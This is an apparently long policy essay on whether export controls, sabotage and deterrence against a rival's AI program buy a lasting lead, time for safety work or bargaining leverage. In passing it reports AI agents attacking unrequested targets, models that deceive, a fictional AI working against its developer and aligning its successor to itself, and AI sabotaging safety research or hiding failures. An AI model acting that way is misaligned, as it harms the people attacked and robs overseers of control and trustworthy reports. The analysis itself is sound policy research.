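Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* makes a technical case against Fearon. The scenario is a peacetime surprise attack in the mid-2030s, when most of the target's weapons would be in known places and only a few submarines would be hard to find. The attacker would shoot down whatever missiles survived. America now has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of a hit, so they would stop about 24 missiles if each engaged a different one. Pimpale's attacker has thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit, which it can afford because AI has made them far cheaper. The defender would respond with countermeasures, but the attacker, with better AI, would adapt faster.

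Pimpale estimates that all this would take two to five years after a country gained a sufficient lead in AI. The 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes delay would produce would at most match the low end of that range. Unless the lead widened, the rival would have equally good AI before the interceptors were ready, and the attacker would lose its edge in adapting. Pimpale also accepts that physical experiments would eventually limit the pace of military research, however capable the AI. A decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power therefore seems to require runaway growth, which the 2026 evidence doesn't establish.

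A lead could still matter a lot without being decisive. Fearon concedes that a state able to clear intruders from its own networks while disabling an enemy's communications would fight much better in a conventional war, at least for a time. Better AI targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. It could also help the United States. Fearon guesses that once both sides have such AI, it will favor the defender, because attacking troops have to expose themselves to cross ground. Nuclear threats are also less believable over marginal territory than over a country's survival, so conventional strength can matter more in those disputes.

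Economic advantages are harder to deter. No government would threaten nuclear war because its companies were losing customers. Much of Anthropic's favorable scenario for 2028 depends on such advantages. In that scenario, American AI runs much of the world economy, the best researchers move to where the frontier is, and more countries want to be partners, which enlarges the market further. These advantages could last for years and might well be worth an export rule. But they are a smaller gain than the military dominance Aschenbrenner describes, and would justify smaller risks.

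### Theft and slow adoption

A rival that steals the leader's newest model erases most of the leader's advantage in models. If the rival has fewer chips, it may fall behind again, but if it steals the newest model once a year, it will never be much more than a year behind. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, as Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reported. When that period ended in June 2026, Chinese models were still behind American ones. This doesn't rule out leaks, because a lab that learns a method still needs the chips to use it.

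Tighter security could slow this kind of catching up. Pimpale suspects that AI labs are close together today largely because researchers take secrets with them when they change jobs, and can imagine governments stopping that. But the leader also gives away some of its advantage by selling its product. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs distill American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts and also use them as tools for their own research, so they get some of the feedback that was supposed to leave them behind. A leader could keep its best models to itself or limit them to trusted customers, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. But it would then lose some of the revenue that pays for the next generation of chips. An article in Lawfare is more pessimistic about denial in general, arguing that three years of chip controls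 opened no durable gap.

Adoption also takes time. AI might produce a brilliant design for a drone swarm, but Fearon points out that a country would still have to build factories, organize production and train its forces, making thousands of disputed decisions along the way. Suppose the leader gets the design 6 months before its rival but takes 24 months to field the drones, while the rival takes 15. The rival's drones would enter service 3 months earlier. Anthropic expects militaries to field new AI capabilities within weeks. That is more plausible for software that finds security flaws than for anything that has to be manufactured. Anthropic also recognizes that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster.

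Cheap models that are a few months old may be good enough for most uses, in which case a lead at the frontier brings in fewer customers than its size suggests. There are some signs of this in the market. On OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many different models, Chinese open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) went from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026, according to Lawfare. But a single service is a poor guide to the world market, and Anthropic observes that businesses have adopted these models less than the closed American ones.

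Manufacturing may matter more the longer the contest lasts. Pimpale thinks a slower arrival of advanced AI would tend to favor China, which has more industrial capacity for building chips and powering data centers. If so, a 12-month American lead could be worth less in 2035 than in 2028.

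## The view that delay buys time for safety work

A temporary lead is still useful if the leader uses it to be cautious. The leader slows its rival, then slows itself at the stage where AI becomes dangerous, and still arrives first. In the month-24 example, the leader used 10 months of an 18-month lead this way and finished 8 months ahead. Unlike the hope for a lasting lead, this plan does not depend on runaway growth or a way to overcome nuclear deterrence. But it works only if the leader knows roughly how far ahead it is and is willing to give up some of that lead, the rival does not catch up in the meantime, and the extra months make AI safer.

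Amodei thinks a delay would now give safety researchers useful time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because using the models of that time to study the dangers of AI agents would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those dangers directly. He also thinks less time is left. In a 2026 incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

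### How much time a lead contains

A leader that is six months ahead can pause for more than six months before its rival catches up. Gan uses an estimate that catching up would take about a year, because a rival that can no longer copy new discoveries has to make its own.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), another of Gan's papers, treats the lead as a budget of months. If the leader reaches any milestone later than it would have at full speed by more than that budget, the rival could overtake it there. Months spent early can't be spent again, so a leader with a budget of 12 months that spends 8 on today's models has 4 left for the systems that come after.

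A month of delay is probably more useful late in AI development than early. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that going too fast is riskier late in the process, and that a slowdown then also gives researchers smarter AI to help with safety work. Gan (2026) builds this into a model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. The second half of the improvement takes only about 3 of those months, and Gan assigns it three quarters of the danger. A leader that stops at the first sign of trouble may therefore use up its lead when delay helps least, but if it waits for unmistakable warning signs, it might have only weeks to act.

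The leader can also use only the part of its lead that it is sure of for safety work. If its intelligence agencies can only estimate that the rival is between 4 and 14 months behind, a cautious government will plan on 4. Delay from covert sabotage is especially hard to use, because the saboteur may never learn whether the tampering worked. With a chip shortage, analysts can at least count data centers and estimate how many chips the rival is missing.

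When the leader slows down, its lead shrinks by less than the time it gives up. The AI Futures Project points out that when American companies slow down, Chinese companies do too, because they have less capable models to distill and worse algorithms to steal.

### Does a wider gap make a race safer?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give a simple formal argument that a lead makes room for caution. Their model works like this:

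1. Chance gives each team a capability, *c*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
3. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
4. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's working AI is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team minds losing to a rival as much as it minds a disaster.

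Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ, which is then roughly what winning is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team stays out of the contest as long as the first amount is no larger than the second, and the most safety that the leader can afford is:

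leader's safety = Δ / *e* (but never more than 1)

With enmity at 1 and a gap of 0.2, the leader accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster. If the gap grows to 0.6, the chance falls to 40 percent. The leader wins in both cases, but it can be more careful when its rival is weaker, which is what advocates of delay hope for.

But enmity matters as much as the gap. Suppose a campaign of sabotage doubles the gap from 0.2 to 0.4 but also raises the rival's enmity from 0.5 to 1. The leader's safety stays at 0.4. In this model, slowing the rival makes the race safer only if it increases the gap by a larger proportion than it increases enmity.

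Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge of capabilities can raise the risk. The table applies their formulas to two teams, each with a capability between 0 and 2.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% |

When neither team knows where it stands, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning too little to justify the added risk. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take that risk. When both positions are public, the leader cuts safety whenever the other team is close behind. This is a problem for the plan to use a lead for safety work, since a leader has to know it is ahead to use its lead that way. But in a later formal model of races for dangerous military technology, public knowledge of positions is usually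 less risky than private knowledge, because states that discover a wide gap compete less. The exception is a race in which a small edge in performance makes victory much more likely, and people who expect runaway growth in AI think they are in such a race.

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) drops that assumption and finds that a state can be more dangerous when it is behind than when it has caught up. In its model, two states gradually learn about a technology. In each period, a state can wait or deploy what it has, and it can choose a weaker version that it understands better. The state that is behind has only its crudest version to deploy. If losing would be terrible and the crude version has a decent chance of working, it deploys right away and accepts the full risk. If it had caught up,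 it could have deployed something equally powerful at much lower risk. In one example, the chance of disaster per attempt is 11 percent for the state that is behind and 1 percent once it has caught up. The leader may then take more risk to end the race before its rival causes a disaster.

Helping the leader therefore fails if it leaves the rival frustrated but still in contention. Stafford and colleagues compare that rival to a runner who has fallen back just far enough that cheating is the only way to win. A runner much farther back accepts defeat, so a very large gap is safe again. They suggest that, when enmity is high, outsiders could reduce the danger by helping the weaker state catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the other stops competing.

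A year or two of delay could easily put a rival in the dangerous middle. If China's AI were 18 months behind, it would still be very capable, and a determined rival won't give up. But the danger depends on whether the rival could win the contest by deploying its older system early. If only the most advanced AI can win, a rival 18 months behind gains little by rushing and may keep working until it has something better.

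Some experimental evidence supports the worry about rivals that fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. People playing a laboratory game are poor stand-ins for governments, but the result matches what Stafford's model predicts when enmity is high.

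A wide gap may still make the leader more willing to stop. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a leader that fears catastrophe and is likely to win pauses even if its rival keeps going. When the two are nearly level, fear of the rival's advantage can outweigh fear of catastrophe, and both race. Delaying a rival could therefore make the leader more careful but the rival more reckless.

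### A slowdown in fiction

*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario written as a forecast by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, has a branch in which a leader does slow down. An American company called OpenBrain finds signs that its most advanced AI is working against it, while a Chinese competitor is only about two months behind. In this branch, OpenBrain restricts the system, confirms that it is dangerous and shuts it down. It then goes back to older models and builds successors whose reasoning people can read.

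Two months would not have been long enough for all this. In the story, the American government takes most of the computing power of OpenBrain's domestic competitors and gives it to OpenBrain, so that the company can slow down without falling behind. This also removes the domestic competitors that might have overtaken it. AI 2027 doesn't endorse everything that happens in this ending and describes its technical assumptions about alignment as optimistic. The ending is useful mainly for showing how much has to go right: the company has to notice the problem in time, its leaders have to choose caution, the government has to act within weeks, and the safety work has to succeed on the first serious attempt.

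### Do leaders spend their leads?

Anthropic, the company that has argued most publicly for using an American lead for safety work, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026.

In a September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, on its own, the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. He did not commit the company to any particular delay. Limits on the pace of progress, he wrote, would need coordination among companies, probably with government support, and eventually among countries. He argues that coordinated pacing would let developers do the safety work without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead.

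Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favorably to Amodei's proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse but questions whether the industry should police itself. A slowdown that preserved the current ranking would benefit the leading company, and Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

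Even a company that sincerely wants to slow down for safety work has a reason not to be the first to do so. A 12-month delay to China's program adds 12 months to the American lead, but it adds nothing to the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. If either slows down alone, the other can pass it long before any Chinese company does. Domestic competition can therefore use up a country's hard-won lead.

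Gan tries to measure this effect with three American labs. A lab that hurries improves its own chance of winning customers, but a catastrophe would ruin all three, so each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates by hurrying. In his main example, a racing lab accepts a month's delay only if the gain in safety is 33 times what the three labs would require if they acted together. If one lab cuts its research to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50 percent of their compute to 35 percent, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If all three made the same cut, the risk would fall to 6 percent. With two racing labs instead of three, the risk is 53 percent even without a common limit.

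Gan chose the strength of the competition so that racing labs would spend half of their compute on research, so his results aren't independent evidence that competition is this strong. The 75 percent figure is an illustrative judgment from the AI Futures Project. When Gan starts from 25 percent instead, racing labs still go much faster than they would under a common limit, but commercial rivalry accounts for less of the difference.

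A government could make all of its country's AI companies slow down together. The AI Futures Project suggests, for example, that it could require them to devote 70 percent of their compute to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research that they publish. Another option would let them do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

Washington has not adopted anything like this. On September 29, 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for safety controls and audits. Gan observes that the accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed. Audits might still lead companies to do more safety work, but in his model, labs that raise the safety share of their compute from 5 to 25 percent also race harder, and the risk falls only from 75 to 54 percent.

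*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reported two weeks before the accord that Donald Trump had indicated no interest in pacing. Leicht also warned that if even one major developer refused to take part, almost as much risk would remain. Governments might also be no more cautious than companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Such officials might try to protect a longer lead rather than use it for safety work.

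### What the extra months can achieve

If a government did bind all three American labs, the benefit would depend on how long they could afford to take. These are the results in Gan's model, with a full-speed transition of 18 months:

| Extra months taken by all three labs | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 12 | 47% |
| 37 | 12% |
| 51 | 6% |

The first year of delay helps a lot, but getting the risk down to a low level would take three years or more. Measures short of war probably can't hold back a determined rival for that long.

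In another model, Gan considers a leader that pauses alone for the 12 months or so before the follower overtakes it. If the full-speed transition takes 18 months, and the leader times the pause well and uses it for safety work, Gan puts the worldwide risk at 29 percent. If the transition takes 36 months, a pause of about the same length leaves the risk at 49 percent.

None of these figures is evidence that a year of safety work would succeed. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. He took both numbers from the AI Futures Project, which offered them as an example and said it was highly uncertain about how difficult alignment is. If safety research achieved nothing, going slowly would raise the risk in Gan's model, because people would spend more months exposed to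 dangerous systems.

A company that slowed down would have plenty of safety work to do. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a company that catches its model trying to align its successor to itself rather than to humans. With time to spare, the company could withdraw the model until it had a good fix. It could also choose safer but more expensive designs, such as ones whose reasoning people can read, and pay for other AI systems to watch for agents that have gone rogue. In a close race, a company might skip these steps because they take time and money.

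Giving safety researchers more compute may not make up for having less time. Gan assumes that half of what they normally learn needs no dedicated safety compute, and that the other half grows more slowly than the compute behind it. Under these assumptions, quadrupling the share of compute that goes to safety makes learning only 1.5 times as fast, so a year's work would still take eight months.

AI systems could speed up safety research by doing some of it, but people would still have to judge their proposals. Suppose the systems produced a thousand proposals a month and experts could properly assess fifty. Extra chips would only add to the backlog, which the experts would need more time to work through. The AI Futures Project also expects that AI will at some point be able to sabotage the research it is helping with. People like Amodei worry most about failures that a highly capable system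 might hide, and nobody knows whether solving those would take one year of work or ten.

Progress on safety can also encourage people to take more risk. In Gan's model, making safety research more productive leads racing labs to speed up, which cancels between a quarter and a third of the safety gain. Stafford and colleagues find that a partial improvement can even increase the overall risk. In one of their examples, both states hold back from their most powerful technology if each use carries more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster, but use it at every stage if the chance is below about 17 percent. Lowering the chance from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make disaster more likely overall. This problem is smaller when the states are more hostile, because they are more likely to be using the technology already, before it is made safer.

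### Does it matter how the leader wins the time?

According to the write-up of the compute-denial model, years won by military strikes would probably not be much use for safety, because both sides would be less inclined to use the time carefully. A country whose data centers had just been bombed would hide its AI projects, put them under military control, and give priority to capabilities that could defeat the attacker. The attacker might demand inspections, but a country that accepted them under threat of force would have a strong incentive to cheat.

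The objection that delay buys time for safety work mainly concerns the time before the rival reaches a given capability. Export controls don't affect the leader's own labs, critics and outside evaluators, so the leader can work on safety as well as before. But the rival still reaches the same capability later, and it may be the one that loses control of its AI. The leader's safety work reduces that danger only if the rival adopts the methods or the leader's AI can defend against an out-of-control system elsewhere.

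Export controls don't seem to have made Chinese AI development secretive so far. Chinese companies have kept releasing models that anyone can download despite years of American restrictions. The pressure to hurry may be more of a problem. A developer that is short of chips but wants to keep up may take them from safety research rather than from customers, because customers bring in money.

Controls also make it harder to persuade the rival that the danger is real. Amodei's September essay paired its call for a slowdown with a request that Washington stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took this as more evidence that Washington wants to dominate AI. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security,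 an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary company. Treating AI companies this way would be a step toward the militarized program that the objection predicts, but so far it is only talk. Singer expects that Beijing's position may soften as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

Covert sabotage is closer to bombing in this respect. A lab that discovered tampering would probably start to suspect its own staff and restrict access, and outside safety researchers would be among the first to lose it. Poisoning a model is also dangerous because the model may then behave in ways that neither its developers nor the saboteur intended.

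## The view that delay buys bargaining leverage

States can also trade away the measures that cause delay. The United States could lift chip controls in return for rare earths, and China could refrain from sabotage in return for limits on American AI. On this view, even a control that the rival will eventually get around is useful for as long as the rival would make concessions to have it lifted.

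Delay can give a state leverage in three ways:

- **Relief:** the state offers to lift a measure already in force, such as a chip ban, in exchange for something it wants.
- **The threat of more:** it warns that it will add new measures unless the rival gives way.
- **A stronger position:** its measures have put it ahead, so the rival may prefer to settle now rather than face a state with much better AI later.

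To use delay as leverage, the leader needs a believable promise as well as a believable threat. A rival that expects a chip ban to return next month won't concede much to have it lifted. If it expects sabotage either way, it has no reason to give way. And if it thinks the leader will break any deal once its lead is large enough, it may not sign one.

Suppose a measure would do the rival an amount of harm *H*. The rival thinks it will suffer that harm with probability *p* if it refuses a demand and probability *q* if it complies. Then:

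largest concession worth making = (*p* − *q*) × *H*

| Situation (harm = 100) | *p* | *q* | Largest concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm threat, firm promise | 90% | 10% | 80 |
| Firm threat, doubtful promise | 90% | 60% | 30 |
| Weak threat, firm promise | 50% | 10% | 40 |
| A control that will stay whatever happens | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Making the promise 10 points more believable is worth exactly as much as making the threat 10 points more believable.

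### Sabotage as a route to agreed limits

MAIM is an attempt to get leverage from the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state that tries to build superintelligence alone may be able to dominate its rivals if it keeps control of the AI, and endangers them all if it loses control. Its rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project before it is finished. A state that expects sabotage gains less from racing alone, and may come to prefer limits that both sides can check.

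Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that AI projects are easy targets for now. The largest data centers give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground, most labs have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting a project against all this would take time and money away from research. They also doubt that wary states would accept a voluntary halt without some way to detect and stop cheating, and they argue that the threat of sabotage would provide one. They want states to agree on a ladder of escalating responses and to open their projects to verification. The threat would have to hold for some years, until states could move to a system that is easier to verify.

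Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project, whereas under nuclear deterrence they threaten to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts against Iran's nuclear program. They argue that because MAIM works by spoiling the project, it can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. But anonymity weakens a promise to stop the sabotage, because a victim that can't identify the saboteur can't tell whether a rival has kept that promise.

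In the IAPS essay on deterrence, Oscar Delaney breaks the argument into three premises, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent likely).
2. If so, China will take actions that delay American AI development by at least six months (about 60 percent).
3. If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war (about 60 percent).

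Multiplying these estimates, which are Delaney's personal judgments, gives about a 25 percent chance that the dynamics MAIM describes will slow AI by at least six months. If each estimate is off by up to 10 points, the result could be anywhere from 15 to 39 percent.

The second premise already includes a six-month delay, so by Delaney's numbers the chance of a delay from Chinese attacks is really 42 percent. That consists of a 25 percent chance that the United States backs down and a 17 percent chance that it doesn't, which leaves two nuclear powers in an open-ended fight over data centers.

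Delaney gives reasons to doubt each step. China might trust its nuclear weapons to protect it, fear American retaliation, or expect to catch up quickly by stealing models. American leaders might think that backing down would look weak. China could make backing down easier by limiting its own AI too, and Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably be willing to. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate.

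### Red lines and empty threats

A threat of sabotage needs a red line, the point at which the sabotage begins. Hendrycks's main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs develop the next generation of AI without human involvement. MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that labs will approach this point gradually. A state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack, and its rival would have to judge the progress from outside, when even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast this red line with the one in nuclear deterrence, which is a nuclear attack. MIRI also argues that MAIM is circular, because the threat of sabotage is meant to win inspections, but the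 state making the threat needs inspections to know when to carry it out.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, by most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to respond. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. No rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although nobody has defined exactly which attacks would bring retaliation. They accept that a word like "AGI" is too vague to serve as a red line, but expect talks to make the limits clearer over time. If talks fail, early, mild sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far.

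Ambiguity may well be enough to frighten a rival. But it weakens the promise of safety more than the threat, because a state that doesn't know where the line is can't tell how much restraint would keep it safe. The power grid is also an easier case, because a government knows whether it has blacked out another country's cities, while there may be no particular day on which AI research stops needing people.

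Another objection is that sabotage only delays a project. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have hit. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued more slowly. These were only a few games, but they fit the general pattern of sabotage slowing projects without stopping them. If winning seems to bring permanent dominance, the prospect of losing some months may not deter anyone. The saboteur would then have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which is much more likely to lead to war.

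Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that halting its AI program hurts a state about as much as having it sabotaged, because the state loses the program either way. The concession in the formula is then as large as the harm. Since *p* − *q* can't be more than 1, the state never gains by complying, however believable the threat and the promise are.

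Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can limit the threat of sabotage to the most dangerous methods. The target would have to give up recursion but could keep the rest of its program, so complying would harm it less than being sabotaged. That works if a state can do well with slower methods. A government convinced that recursion is the only way to win will see little difference between abandoning it and conceding the race.

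They also argue that the threat helps even if the target continues its program, because the target has to spend money on protection and reveals its intentions by refusing to negotiate. Those are real benefits, but a state could get them without a bargain.

MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, which outsiders can monitor more easily. It also suggests combining threats with inducements and assurances that the benefits will be shared. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, goes further and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

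### What a leader can promise

A leader that hopes to negotiate from a stronger position has to make an especially difficult promise. The rival is supposed to accept limits because of what the leader could do with its lead, so the leader has to promise not to do those things later. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would still bind it after it gained a decisive strategic advantage, when international pressure would no longer work on it.

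Delaney considers building the promise into the AI itself. The United States could write into its models' specifications that they must not help overthrow foreign governments, and that they must block attempts to build a new AI without this safeguard. China would still need a way to check what the models had learned, and Delaney thinks Washington may be reluctant to accept such tight limits. He also notes that even a dominant United States might find it too costly to disempower China, especially if some Chinese nuclear weapons survived. That gives China some reason to trust a promise, but not a strong one when its survival is at stake.

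A lead also gives no leverage if the rival expects to close it. If China expects to be only a few months behind regardless, it can wait instead of making concessions.

### Keeping a control or trading it

Once a state trades a control away, the control no longer slows the rival. By the earlier formula for export controls, a rival held to a tenth of its normal effective compute arrives about 13 months late if that compute grows 7.8-fold a year. If the leader lets in enough chips to raise the rival to a fifth, the delay falls to about 9 months. The leader should therefore want a concession worth at least the roughly four months of delay it gives up.

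But a leader that will never sell gets no leverage, because the rival expects the control to stay no matter what it does, as in the last row of the table. People who hope for a lasting lead and want Washington to stop selling China advanced chips are asking it to give up this bargaining. They may be right if the delay is worth more than anything China would offer.

Some controls are easier to trade than others. Officials can approve a shipment under a license rule without repealing the rule, but lifting a ban written into law would take an act of Congress. If the other side breaks the deal, access to rented computing power is easier to take back than chips. But access that Washington can withdraw overnight is worth less to China than chips in its own data centers.

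As China builds substitutes for American chips, a control does it less harm and so wins a smaller concession. If the harm falls by a third each year, a control that could win a concession worth 80 today could win one worth 53 next year and 36 the year after. Yet in the compute-denial model, cutting chip production delayed the rival most when it began early, so a control may be most useful to keep at the same time that trading it would win the most. Waiting might still bring a larger concession, since a government that takes superintelligence seriously might offer more for chips, and Delaney expects China to become much more aware of superintelligence in the coming years.

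### Chips for minerals in 2025

In 2025 Washington used its export controls in trade bargaining more than once, mainly to get minerals. In April it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and in July it reversed the decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to an agreement on Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets. Beijing soon began discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20, so Washington would have gained little by offering more of them.

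In late September, the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Ten days later, China announced sweeping new controls on rare earths. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, each agreed to suspend his country's new measure for a year. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) also lists a Chinese commitment to end retaliation against American chipmakers. Because both suspended measures were only weeks old, the deal mostly returned the two governments to their early September positions.

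Trump loosened the controls again in December, when he said Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. He announced no Chinese concession in return. Relaxing a control on these terms can earn a government money, but it doesn't limit the rival's AI.

China has only partly kept its commitment on minerals. Rare-earth shipments in November 2026 were still far below their level before the trade war escalated, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

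### The summits of 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced promises to buy American farm goods and Boeing jets, and a new Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods", as China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) reported. Advanced AI chips are highly sensitive, so that board seems an unlikely place to bargain over them. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged that Beijing wanted to gain time and prevent new tariffs and export controls. If so, the threat of more controls gave China a reason to keep talking, whether or not Washington had asked for anything specific in return.

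AI moved into the trade talks over the summer. In September, the two countries' negotiators discussed it during their economic and trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi then visited Washington from September 23 to 25. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results, which include:

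- a China–US AI Dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange planned for November
- a communication channel for AI incidents
- an arrangement for $30 billion of reciprocal tariff cuts
- an extension of the trade truce, which now runs to January 10, 2027.

The list doesn't mention chip controls. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) said the short extension pushed technology restrictions and rare earths into the next round of talks. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

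There is little sign that controls secured the AI channel. Neither government announced any relief in exchange for it, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) report in *Before the first AI crisis* that American officials had described plans for an incident line before the two presidents met. Both countries would want such a channel anyway, since each would like a quick warning if the other lost control of a dangerous model. A state needs leverage to get concessions that the other side would rather not make, such as data center inspections or a limit on training runs. The summits produced no concessions of that kind, so they haven't tested whether offering chips could secure them.

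The channel may not amount to much yet. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that the dialogue would cover assessing advanced models before deployment and keeping them under human oversight. A week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

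Washington then tightened its controls three days before the Shenzhen summit. The November rule on remote access covers shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's view that the rule reflected the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had resigned from Nvidia that month. Members of Congress from both parties were also pressing for a tougher line.

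Pressure of this kind makes the threat of further controls more believable, but it weakens any promise to hold off if China makes a concession. If scandals and votes in Congress drive new controls, China has less reason to think that a concession would prevent them. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

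EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported that the Shenzhen meeting produced no new agreement on tariffs or rare earths either. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described an understanding on AI safety, but other reports of the meeting mention at most a general pledge to cooperate on AI.

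Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that China had learned to keep its promises "step by step". This is sensible when the other side's promises are doubtful, and it leaves Beijing with something to withhold if Washington becomes tougher. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks China has benefited more from the year's diplomacy, and counts an easing of the technology embargo among its gains.

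Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that stopping the "spiral of additional export controls" was very important for China, and that its officials should negotiate "night and day" before the G20 summit in Miami in December. If she is right, the November rule gives Washington a new concession to offer at the summit. Because the rule works through licenses, Trump could offer to approve some without repealing the rule, though each approval would reduce the delay.

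## The view that delay buys little and can backfire

Skeptics think that measures short of war cost a determined rival only a little time and can leave the state that uses them worse off. A rival that can't buy foreign chips may build up its own chipmakers. One that discovers sabotage may strike back, hide its program or conclude that a war is coming. The state that imposes the measures also pays for them, mostly in lost sales. These problems don't all come with the same measures:

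| Problem | Export controls | Cyberattack and covert sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic substitution | The main objection | Minor, since the victim still wants the same chips |
| Retaliation | Mostly through other goods, such as rare earths | In kind, against the attacker's own AI projects |
| Concealment | Buyers hide where their chips come from | The target hides the program itself |
| Alarm at an attack | Only indirect, since a license rule isn't an attack | Strong if the victim can identify the saboteur |
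| Lost sales | Yes | No |

### A protected market for Huawei

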